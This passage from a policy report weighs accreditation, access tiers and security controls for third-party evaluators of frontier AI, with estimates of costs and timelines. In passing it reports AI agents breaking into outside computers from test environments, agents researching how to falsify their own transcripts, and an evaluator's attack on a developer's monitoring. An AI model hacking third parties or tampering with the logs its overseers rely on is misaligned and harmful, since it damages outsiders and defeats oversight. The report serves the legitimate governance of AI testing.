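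METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. Its operating budget was about $8.2 million in 2025, according to *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page on the nonprofit data site Impala. That figure is second-hand and probably out of date, since METR told donors that it hired researchers, a chief operating officer and policy staff between March and June 2026.

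Skilled staff are expensive. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile commentary on a METR job advertisement, quotes a salary of $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating computer break-ins. The middle of that range is about 6% of $8.2 million. METR's work also costs more than its budget shows, because developers let it use their models for free. According to Ottenheimer, OpenAI donated roughly $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation alone.

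METR is large for a private evaluator. In *Third-Party Evals*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, the head of Harmony Intelligence described a year-old company that had four research engineers and worked only on catastrophic risks. The hypothetical six-person nonprofit is therefore not an extreme case.

METR relies mainly on donations from individuals, pooled funds, and foundations such as Pew and Packard. It also receives some government money from the UK's AI Security Institute and through a contract with the EU's AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The field as a whole depends heavily on a few donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million in grants during 2026 from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, though Epoch mostly does research and builds benchmarks.

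*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, to the organization that ran it and that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so. The same few outsiders appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The outsiders' funding was more concentrated than would be expected by chance. These counts cover only what developers and funders disclose, so they miss confidential government tests.

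### How many can test for each risk

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the field as a few specialized private evaluators, often focused on one kind of risk, and a few government agencies. The table lists the main organizations known for testing frontier models for each risk.

| Risk | Private specialists | Government testers |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Irregular | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
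| Biological weapons | SecureBio | The same two |
| Loss of control | METR | UK AI Security Institute |
| Scheming and other hidden misbehaviour | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce | UK AI Security Institute |
| Nuclear weapons | None known | US National Nuclear Security Administration |

The table is incomplete. Curi notes that many companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, evaluate AI systems for clients. But Booz Allen's head of AI thinks many existing evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes vulnerable software. Adding such firms to the table would make the field look larger without adding many people who can test for catastrophic risks.

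For most of these risks, the failure of even one applicant would matter. If SecureBio lost its accreditation for a few months over a weakness in its office network, developers might have no experienced private tester for biological risks. By contrast, a cybersecurity scheme with a hundred assessor firms can suspend one without interrupting anyone's tests.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies will strain the field further. In October 2026, METR had six employees at Anthropic, equal in number to about a quarter of its technical staff. If all six companies that signed the White House accord hosted teams of that size, the teams would need 36 people, more than METR's whole technical staff.

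### How long a test lasts

Evaluators usually work to the developer's release schedule. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times. The figures below come from the cases described earlier, plus the EU's suggested minimum.

| Assessment | Time |
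|---|---|
| A typical round of Irregular's hacking tests | 48 to 72 hours |
| METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI | 6 days on site |
| METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | 10 business days |
| METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring | 3 weeks |
| Suggested minimum for most tests under the EU's Code | 20 business days |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | 6 weeks |
| METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 | 11 weeks |

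The longer assessments mostly examine a company, while tests tied to a model's release are short. Even a government institute can run out of time. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration to confirm the fix.

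In the second half of 2026, Anthropic alone had at least three new frontier models in outside testing (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5), or about one every two months, and other large developers were releasing models too. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation reports on only two models for 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Those reports are not METR's full output, because it has deliberately moved some of its effort from single models to whole companies. Even so, no private evaluator could spend a month on every new frontier model.

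### The case for formal requirements

The case for making evaluators meet formal requirements has four premises:

1. Evaluators hold things worth stealing.
2. Informal trust doesn't protect those things well enough.
3. A formal scheme would protect them better.
4. The scheme would cost less, in lost or delayed testing, than the harm it avoided.

There is little doubt about the first, because thieves used METR's key for three weeks and enthusiasts reportedly reached Mythos through a contractor's login. But it holds only for evaluators with privileged access, so it supports requirements only for them.

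The evidence for the second is fairly good. Developers had chosen METR, Irregular and the contractor in the Mythos case without any public standard, and all three had security failures within a few months. But informal arrangements don't always fail. After the summer's incidents, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside.

The third premise is the most doubtful, at least for existing schemes. Attestation, clearance and registration each failed to prevent some of the incidents described earlier. Inspecting financial auditors and changing who paid pollution auditors worked better, probably because those reforms addressed the cause more directly. The premise is therefore plausible for a scheme built around known failures, such as unchecked internet connections, but weak for a general certificate.

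### Do outside evaluations change what developers do?

The fourth premise depends on how useful a lost test would have been. If developers act on what evaluators find, a rule that delays testing could leave a dangerous model unfixed. The delay does less harm if developers mostly ignore the findings.

The best evidence is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

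The study then looked for public evidence that anyone had responded to the findings. Of the 211 findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86%, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. A response counted only if the company said explicitly that it was responding to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

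The 86% counts a developer as not having responded even if it fixed the problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so it may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored. Developers may act most on findings that evaluators report privately before release, and a study of published reports would miss many of these. A company can also document a fix that doesn't work. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, could confirm its repair of GPT-5.5's safeguards before the release. The study shows that the public can rarely see outside testing change anything, but the testing may still have effects that aren't made public.

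The other 25 significant findings did get a documented response, which is about seven a year. If formal requirements reduced outside testing by a fifth for one year while evaluators adjusted, and responses fell in proportion, the public record would contain one or two fewer fixes. That would be a small loss in exchange for preventing someone from using an unreleased model without safeguards for three weeks. But findings are not equally important, and one missed biological danger could do more harm than every leak described so far. The one-fifth reduction is also an assumption, and a badly designed scheme could reduce testing by much more.

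Belfer Center researchers compared evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. This suggests that formal requirements for evaluators could be paired with a requirement that developers answer the evaluators' findings in writing within a set time. Evaluators would then get an answer in return for the extra work, and each test would be more useful.

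### What it would cost in time

Suppose a developer offers the small nonprofit one month of access, starting on 1 March 2027, to a model it plans to release on 1 April. The nonprofit has no credentials and starts working toward three that day: laboratory accreditation, a security assessment like the one the Pentagon's assessor firms must pass, and a company clearance.

Laboratory accreditation takes six months to a year, so the nonprofit would receive its certificate between September 2027 and March 2028. If the security assessment has a six-month queue, as assessors reported for CMMC in 2026, and the nonprofit's systems already meet the requirements, it would pass in September 2027. The clearance would take seven to nine months and arrive between October and December 2027, on the generous assumption that the nonprofit finds a sponsor immediately and has no foreign ties to review.

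The month of testing would have ended long before the nonprofit held all three credentials. By then, if the developer released a new model every two months, it would have released three to five more. Obtaining the credentials one after another would take 19 to 27 months.

### What it would cost in money

If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including salary, benefits and office space, and works 200 days, a working day costs $1,250. Under these assumptions, the nonprofit with six staff spends $1.5 million a year, and a comparable organization with a hundred staff spends $25 million. Both use developers' models for free. A one-month assessment that occupies all of the nonprofit's staff takes about 100 working days and costs $125,000.

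The cost of each credential also needs some assumptions:

- **Laboratory accreditation.** Assessors charge for ten days at $1,500, and other fees come to $5,000. The nonprofit spends 100 staff days preparing, and the larger organization spends 200.
- **Security assessment.** The nonprofit pays the Pentagon's estimate for a small company, $102,000 including staff time. The larger organization pays twice that.
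- **Clearance.** There is no fee. The nonprofit spends MITRE's average of 138 hours on the foreign-ownership form and 40 days on everything else. The larger organization spends 300 hours, the top of MITRE's range, and 80 days.

| Requirement | Six staff: cost | Six staff: share of yearly spending | Hundred staff: cost | Hundred staff: share of yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accreditation | $145,000 | 9.7% | $270,000 | 1.1% |
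| Security assessment | $102,000 | 6.8% | $204,000 | 0.8% |
| Clearance | $72,000 | 4.8% | $147,000 | 0.6% |
| All three | $319,000 | 21% | $621,000 | 2.5% |

The nonprofit would spend about a fifth of its budget, equal to the cost of two and a half one-month assessments. The larger organization would spend nearly twice as much, but as a share of its budget this would be only about an eighth as large. Changing the assumed cost of an employee would alter the percentages somewhat, but small organizations would still spend a much larger share.

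The estimate could be too low. It leaves out safes, approved computer systems and any work needed to bring the nonprofit's security up to the standard. If the security assessment cost the Small Business Administration's upper figure of $594,000 in total, the three credentials would cost 54% of the nonprofit's yearly spending. Later years would be cheaper, because the security assessment is valid for three years and most of the procedures would already exist.

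The nonprofit could also spend the $319,000 on testing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator explained that testing whether a model can exploit serious unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. The $319,000 would be enough for at least three flaws. One developer told him that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, but the incidents of 2026 should discourage saving money this way.

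Few evaluators would need all three credentials, and the calculation is a good argument against asking for them all. But laboratory accreditation alone would take more than a month of work by the nonprofit's whole staff.

### Sharing the fixed costs

Costs like these favour large audit and consulting firms, which already have compliance departments. These firms are entering the field even without formal requirements. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is meant to create a full-service evaluation practice. If requirements also pushed out the small specialists, developers would have more assessors to choose from but fewer who were good at elicitation.

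Small evaluators could share a compliance service that would manage their laptops, store their keys, monitor usage for signs of theft, and maintain test environments, regularly checking them for openings to the internet. An accreditor could assess the service once and then check only what each member did for itself. If the service employed three security staff and spent another $250,000 a year on audits and software, it would cost $1 million a year, or $100,000 for each of ten members. That is 7% of the nonprofit's spending. Hiring its own security engineer would take 17%, and one engineer couldn't watch the logs every night.

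Evaluators already share some software and office space, which are small precedents for a shared compliance service. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at large scale, for others to use, and at least one government unit uses it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff. Gyges considers METR understaffed and too close to Anthropic to check it properly. A shared compliance service should avoid sharing offices with AI companies' staff, since it would hold evidence about every developer its members tested.

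Sharing would also concentrate the risk, since one break-in could expose ten evaluators and one bad configuration could spread to all of them, as Irregular's did to three developers. Each member would need its own keys and separate storage, and outsiders should regularly test the service by attacking it. The service would do little for competence, because each evaluator must do its own elicitation. Within those limits, a shared service is a good answer to the objection about security costs.

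Evaluators can also share the developer's security arrangements by working on its premises, where the developer pays for most of the security. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that on-site evaluators can see sensitive systems under stronger physical controls than remote work allows. But they may come across more secrets by accident, and they depend more on the developer's goodwill.

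### Approving evaluators in advance

The nonprofit is delayed because it waits for an offer before it applies. An accreditor could instead approve the organization and its named staff before any particular model exists. When an offer came, someone would need to check only new staff, conflicts of interest and the test environment, which should take days.

Advance approval makes sense because an evaluator changes more slowly than the models it tests. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model shouldn't carry over to the next. But the evaluator's procedures and staff can usually carry over, as long as it reports important changes. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on contract terms in advance too, covering access, security, independence and legal protection. They suggest templates so that the parties don't have to draft each agreement from scratch.

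Approval in advance works only if the queue for approval is cleared before the requirement takes effect, as the problems with CMMC show. New state laws leave some time to do this. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed Senate Bill 813 in September 2026, in a version that lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations. These organizations must have their designation by 2028, but developers don't have to use them. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut is starting smaller, with a pilot of up to five organizations.

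From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers there to have an independent audit every year, which creates demand for auditors. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have required an assessment by a licensed organization every six months. Charnock and colleagues propose continuous embedded assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. For ten developers, that means ten audits a year under the Illinois law, 20 assessments under the FRONTIER Act and at least 40 reports under the Charnock proposal. A field this small might manage the Illinois audits, but it would need far more people to carry out the Charnock proposal, whether or not anyone accredited them.

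Evaluators still waiting for accreditation should be able to do less sensitive work under provisional approval. Otherwise, new organizations would have no way to gain the experience that an accreditor wants to see.

### Early rules or none

Rules written now could lock in poor methods, especially since evaluators haven't settled how best to test. One open question is when to test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Axios that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want to test during training. A law that required only a pre-release test would miss the risks from internal use that embedded evaluators are meant to examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

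The field's small size and rapid change are a serious objection to detailed rules about methods. They are a weaker argument for having no rules, because developers then decide who tests their models, what those testers may see and how long they get. Curi describes the September 2026 search for acceptable evaluators as a race with no agreed way of choosing them. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, and a former adviser to President Trump proposed the programmer John Carmack. A White House official said that the top companies needed to reach a consensus themselves.

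Developers' choices also become habits. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI's terms in late 2025 let evaluators publish without its approval only after a model's release, and only results from tests they had run independently on the released model. Evaluators had less freedom to publish what they learned from earlier versions. Waiting for better methods would leave terms like these in place longer.

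Legislators could reduce the risk of locking in current methods by requiring a result and leaving the technique open. A rule could require an evaluator to show, before each test, what its agents can reach, without specifying the software used to check. Requirements could also expire after two years unless the accreditor renewed them with published reasons. Each requirement would then be reviewed regularly, though evaluators would face some uncertainty about the next version.

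## Matching the requirements to the depth of access

An evaluator that only queries a model can leak less sensitive information than one that reads the developer's source code. If both had to meet the same requirements, the rules would be needlessly expensive for the first or too weak for the second. Several groups have therefore proposed grading access, but they grade different things, and most say little about what an evaluator must prove at each grade.

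### Access levels for the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate access, but doesn't specify what counts as adequate for a particular test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026; separate from the Charnock proposal for embedded assessments) tries to define this with three access levels (AL), based on evaluators' access to the model, the information they get about it and the time they are allowed.

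| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, including raw reasoning, earlier checkpoints and versions that don't refuse | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how the filters work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probability of each word the model produces | Also the developer's testing methods and technical settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
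| AL3, "white-box" | Also a full view of the model's internal activity, with the power to change it | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the result |

Deeper access, such as to a model's word probabilities, can help an evaluator assess rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator that asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999^1000). With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer, but only if it knows which answer to look for, and the same advice in different words counts as a different answer. The probabilities can also reveal parts of the model's design that the developer wants to keep secret.

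Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They regard AL1 as the minimum and think developers could already offer AL2. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they relied on public information about current practice. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI has chosen Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, as an embedded assessor, so this seems to be starting to change.

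The paper recommends general safeguards, such as accounts that deactivate automatically, but does not set requirements for evaluators at each level. Deriving those requirements from the level numbers alone would be a mistake, because the levels describe how much an evaluator can learn about a model, not how much harm a thief could do with the evaluator's access. AL1 already includes a model that doesn't refuse, which is probably what a criminal with a stolen login would want most.

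### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues come closer to measuring that harm. Their matrix rates eight kinds of access against the risks in their taxonomy. A "high" rating means the access is a primary method of attack, "medium" means it meaningfully helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table leaves out the low ratings.

| What the evaluator can reach | High risks | Medium risks |
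|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Safety bypass | Model theft, weaponization, credential compromise, access persistence |
| Model internals, to read | Model theft, accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponization, credential compromise |
| Model internals, to change | Model manipulation, safety bypass, weaponization, access persistence | Model theft, accidental exposure, credential compromise |
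| System prompts and settings | None | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise, access persistence |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Model manipulation, weaponization, credential compromise |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, safety bypass, credential compromise |
| Tools and outside connections | Access persistence | Safety bypass |
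| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence | Model theft, model manipulation, weaponization, accidental exposure |

Every kind of access carries some risk, and the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous. The matrix is most useful for choosing defences. For example, an evaluator that holds test results mainly needs to prevent leaks, while one that can retrain the model also needs controls against tampering.

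The matrix's ratings are indicative expert judgements. The row on tools and outside connections is the weakest because it has only two ratings, and neither covers an agent breaking into a third party's computers. Anyone using the matrix to vet evaluators would have to add that risk.

Hurel and colleagues also list controls for each risk. They would assess an evaluator's security before granting access, screen its staff, and require it to tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a set number of hours. They make the developer responsible for every control, either alone or jointly with the evaluator. This makes sense given the confusion between Irregular and its clients over who had checked the internet connection.

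RUSI borrowed the AL labels but changed some of their contents. It puts raw reasoning at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include it in AL1. RUSI's AL3 also includes reading the weights, which the original list for that level does not. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore cause a dispute over whether raw reasoning is included, so contracts should list what the evaluator will receive.

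### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions. It is also the most specific about who should do the work at each level.

| Level | Access and length | Who does the audit | Estimated cost | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | An interface to one system and some private information, for a few weeks or months | One organization or small team, with ordinary disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
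| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, safety documents and staff interviews, for months | Accredited evaluators with waiting periods for staff, varied income and published terms | $1 million or more | By mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Everything relevant, over several years | Several accredited auditors whom the developer doesn't pay, under an oversight body | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
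| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that could expose deliberate deception | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement and some clearances | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one in use, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 audit could detect most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit could also detect tampered hardware and hidden training runs. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

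The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that even one AAL-2 audit would cost at least two-thirds of what the six-person nonprofit spends in a year. The nonprofit could still contribute as a subcontractor, which the paper encourages, with a larger organization taking responsibility for the whole audit.

In all three proposals, deeper access allows better tests and gives the evaluator more to protect. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent proposals, because RUSI built on the Charnock levels, and Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood helped write both of the other papers. The proposals also measure different things: what an evaluator receives, what could go wrong, and how far readers can rely on the result. An expert with full access to a model for three days would be at the top of the first scale for model access but could offer only limited assurance.

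An evaluator's security requirements should depend on what it can access, and the competence it must prove should depend on the conclusions it wants to draw. How independent it must be depends on both, because readers have to trust the evaluator when its report rests on private evidence.

### RAND's five security levels

The idea of graded protection for AI models comes largely from RAND (2024), a report by an American research organization on preventing the theft of model weights. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Each of RAND's five levels corresponds to a stronger attacker:

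1. amateurs and untargeted attacks;
2. professional hackers looking for easy opportunities;
3. criminal organizations and insiders;
4. standard operations by the most capable hacking institutions, such as intelligence agencies;
5. a state's highest-priority operations, with almost unlimited resources.

People in the field now use the levels as a common vocabulary. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. This was a personal estimate, since developers don't publish their levels. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn level 5 into a standard that AI companies can adopt.

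An evaluator that held a copy of the weights would need at least the developer's security level, because a thief would go after the weaker copy. If the developer was at level 3, the evaluator would have to withstand attacks by organized criminals and by its own staff, which is a lot to ask of a small nonprofit. The open server from which thieves took METR's key would not have stopped even a level 1 attacker. If foreign states badly wanted the model, the evaluator would need level 4 or 5.

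The report's reasoning also counts against giving evaluators any copy of the weights. Weights are relatively easy to guard while they stay in one place, because most people who use a model need only an interface to it. The files are also so large that a developer has a reasonable chance of noticing someone copying them. A second copy at another organization weakens both advantages, and very few tests need one.

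Most evaluators hold documents and knowledge instead. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to protect because people can pass them on in a conversation or a conference talk. The experts consulted for the paper thought attackers at every level could exploit human weaknesses of this kind.

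For such knowledge, levels 1 and 2 mostly require ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal data classification, separated networks and a programme for detecting insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 add government-standard vetting, isolated buildings, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. An organization can aim for different levels for weights and knowledge. Level 3 seems about right for an evaluator that takes away a developer's internal documents. Levels 4 and 5 would make public-interest research very hard, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some of the measures at these levels may be impossible without government help.

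### Controls that reduce the need for trust

An evaluator has less to prove about its own security if it can't take the developer's files away. Those files are safest when the evaluator works on the developer's premises and machines. The developer can supervise a reading room, issue the laptops and divide the material so that no visitor sees all of it, though visitors can still remember what they read. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this arrangement with the "clean rooms" that companies use when a possible buyer inspects their confidential records.

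Evaluators lose some freedom on site. They may not be able to install their own tools, colleagues who can't travel may have to drop out, and any private test questions end up on the developer's computers. The developer can also see which files the evaluators open and whom they interview, so its staff may be less willing to talk frankly.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site work but judged it not yet feasible, mainly because governments might resist foreign inspectors. That objection applies to compulsory cross-border inspections. METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo Research's work at OpenAI have since shown that voluntary visits are practical.

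A controlled remote interface keeps the weights on the developer's servers and offers the evaluator a fixed set of functions. These could let the evaluator analyse the model's internal activity without copying any weights, which Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access. But the evaluator can't run tests the interface doesn't support, and request limits may leave it with too few answers for a reliable result. An interface also doesn't prevent distillation.

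Every question an evaluator asks the model passes through the developer's servers. Even where the EU's Code stops the developer from storing or analysing the questions, the developer can monitor when evaluators connect, from which device and how much they use the model.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that contains an agent to protect the outside world. It rules out tests on the live internet, although some of those tests could use copies of websites instead. The developer can monitor attempted outgoing connections without seeing the evaluator's questions, and an alert on those connections would have been very useful in the incidents of July 2026.

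A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs the model and the test together, hiding the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. The trials used only small models that were not in commercial service.

Enclaves are the most attractive option in principle because neither side has to trust the other with its secrets. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties have to be online at the same time. Long agent tests would probably be difficult, since evaluators need to look inside a failed run to find out what went wrong. The developer would see little beyond the agreed results and the computing time,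 so a dishonest evaluator could misuse the model unseen unless both sides had to approve the test software in advance.

Short-lived credentials with logging are the least burdensome control. They protect against stolen keys and forgotten accounts, and they interfere with almost no tests if long runs can renew their access automatically. The thieves who stole METR's key used an average of about $29,000 of model time a day. A key that expired daily might have limited the loss to about that amount, if the thieves couldn't get a new one from the same server.

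Logs let the developer see who used the model, when and how much. The questions and answers can stay private if the evaluator encrypts its record of them and an agreed third party opens it only after an alarm. A forum group reportedly got access to Mythos through the login of a contractor's worker. Logging would not have prevented this, but it could have shown afterwards what the group did.

### An illustrative scheme

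The four tiers below combine these proposals with rules from other fields. No developer or regulator has adopted these tiers. Each tier includes the requirements of the one before it.

| Tier | What the evaluator can reach | Competence | Independence | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards on | An unreleased model with its usual safeguards, and basic documents | Relevant past work, or a trial on a public model | Public declaration of owners, funders and ties to developers | Named users, hardware keys, logins that expire, a duty to report incidents |
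| 2. Safeguards off | A model without safeguards, its raw reasoning, its word probabilities or the ability to retrain it, through an interface | A proficiency test for the risk in question, and a containment check before any agent test | No ownership by a developer, and no payment that depends on the result | An outside assessment with a penetration test, background checks on users, live monitoring of usage |
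| 3. Inside the developer | The developer's defences, sensitive internal documents or model internals, normally on the developer's machines | A record of completed assessments, and inspection by peers of work that nobody can repeat | Waiting periods for staff who change sides, and a right to say when redactions affect the findings | Deeper vetting of individuals, reports of suspicious contacts, RAND's level 3 for anything taken away |
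| 4. Holding weights | A stored copy of the model | Evidence that no other arrangement would allow the test | Consent from a public authority as well as the developer | At least the developer's own security level for the same weights |

An evaluator has to meet the requirements of the tier for the most sensitive thing it will access, and it is approved for a specific job as well as a tier. Technical controls can replace some of the security requirements. For example, if an evaluator works on a supervised machine on the developer's premises and takes no files away, there is little reason to assess its own office network.

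Newcomers need a provisional route into tier 2. A new group would first take a proficiency test on an open-weight model with a hidden ability. It could then do up to three assessments within a year, either on a supervised machine or as part of an approved evaluator's team. Checks on identity and conflicts of interest would apply from the first day. At the end, the accreditor would either grant full approval or give reasons for refusing it, and the group could appeal a refusal. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly allows people without accreditation to do limited technical work on an audit.

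The small nonprofit belongs in tier 2. It could meet most of the security requirements through a shared compliance service. The tier requires background checks, not security clearances, so its foreign staff could keep working. If the nonprofit failed the security assessment, it could continue testing from a supervised machine while it fixed the problems.

The audit firm would need tier 3 approval to review a developer's most sensitive documents, although it might never use a model. That approval would cover only checking internal controls. The firm would first need a record of this kind of work, which it could build by reviewing less sensitive documents at tier 1.

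The embedded specialist fits tier 3 best, with most of the vetting applied to its individual researchers. The right to report important redactions matters more to the specialist than to the others because the developer controls most of the specialist's evidence.

### A model that is dangerous through an ordinary interface

Ordinary question-and-answer access is risky when a model can cause serious harm with its usual safeguards on, or when those safeguards are easy to bypass. A scheme based only on depth of access would wrongly treat this as the safest case. The forum group that reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview needed only a working login.

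The tier should therefore also depend on the model. One workable rule would treat any access to a model as tier 2 if the developer had held the model back from general release for safety reasons, or if its predecessor had shown a dangerous ability. Using the predecessor avoids having to test a model before deciding who may test it, which reduces the need for an exemption like the one for hospital laboratories.

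OpenAI already vets some people who use its models only through an interface. Hurel and colleagues describe its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which checks the identity of security researchers before giving them more permissive models. The program covers only cybersecurity, but it shows that such checks are practical.

The rule has a drawback, because most new frontier models would probably start in tier 2. Tier 1 would then cover mainly minor updates and weaker models, so newcomers would depend heavily on the provisional route. A developer could also exaggerate a model's danger to keep out an evaluator it disliked, so the accreditor should confirm the classification within a few days.

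### An urgent investigation after an incident

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that serious incidents trigger a review, which may have to start within days. After the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research needed tier 3 material: transcripts full of raw reasoning and details of how the agents had broken in. If investigators had to apply for approval first, memories would have faded and staff would have changed the systems by the time they arrived.

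The best solution is a list of people who already have tier 3 approval and have agreed to be on call. If the investigation needs a specialist who isn't on the list, an emergency rule could admit that person for two weeks, on supervised machines only, while the accreditor completes the checks. The usual proficiency test could wait, because reconstructing an incident takes different skills from measuring a model's abilities.

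Identity checks, logging and the declaration of conflicts of interest should not wait. A declaration takes about an hour, and readers will want it even more than usual when a developer is under investigation. The accreditor or a regulator should choose the investigators from the list, because the developer has a strong incentive to pick sympathetic ones and narrow what they examine.

The harder problem is that tier 3 relies on the developer's machines, which the incident may have compromised. OpenAI's agents researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and a later incident affected the company's infrastructure. If the machines can't be trusted, investigators might need to take the logs away and examine them on a clean system, which the emergency rule would normally forbid. Developers could prepare by regularly sending sealed copies of their logs to an independent archive. After an incident,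 the archive could open the relevant copies on its own secure machines, so investigators would not have to trust the developer's computers or store the files themselves.
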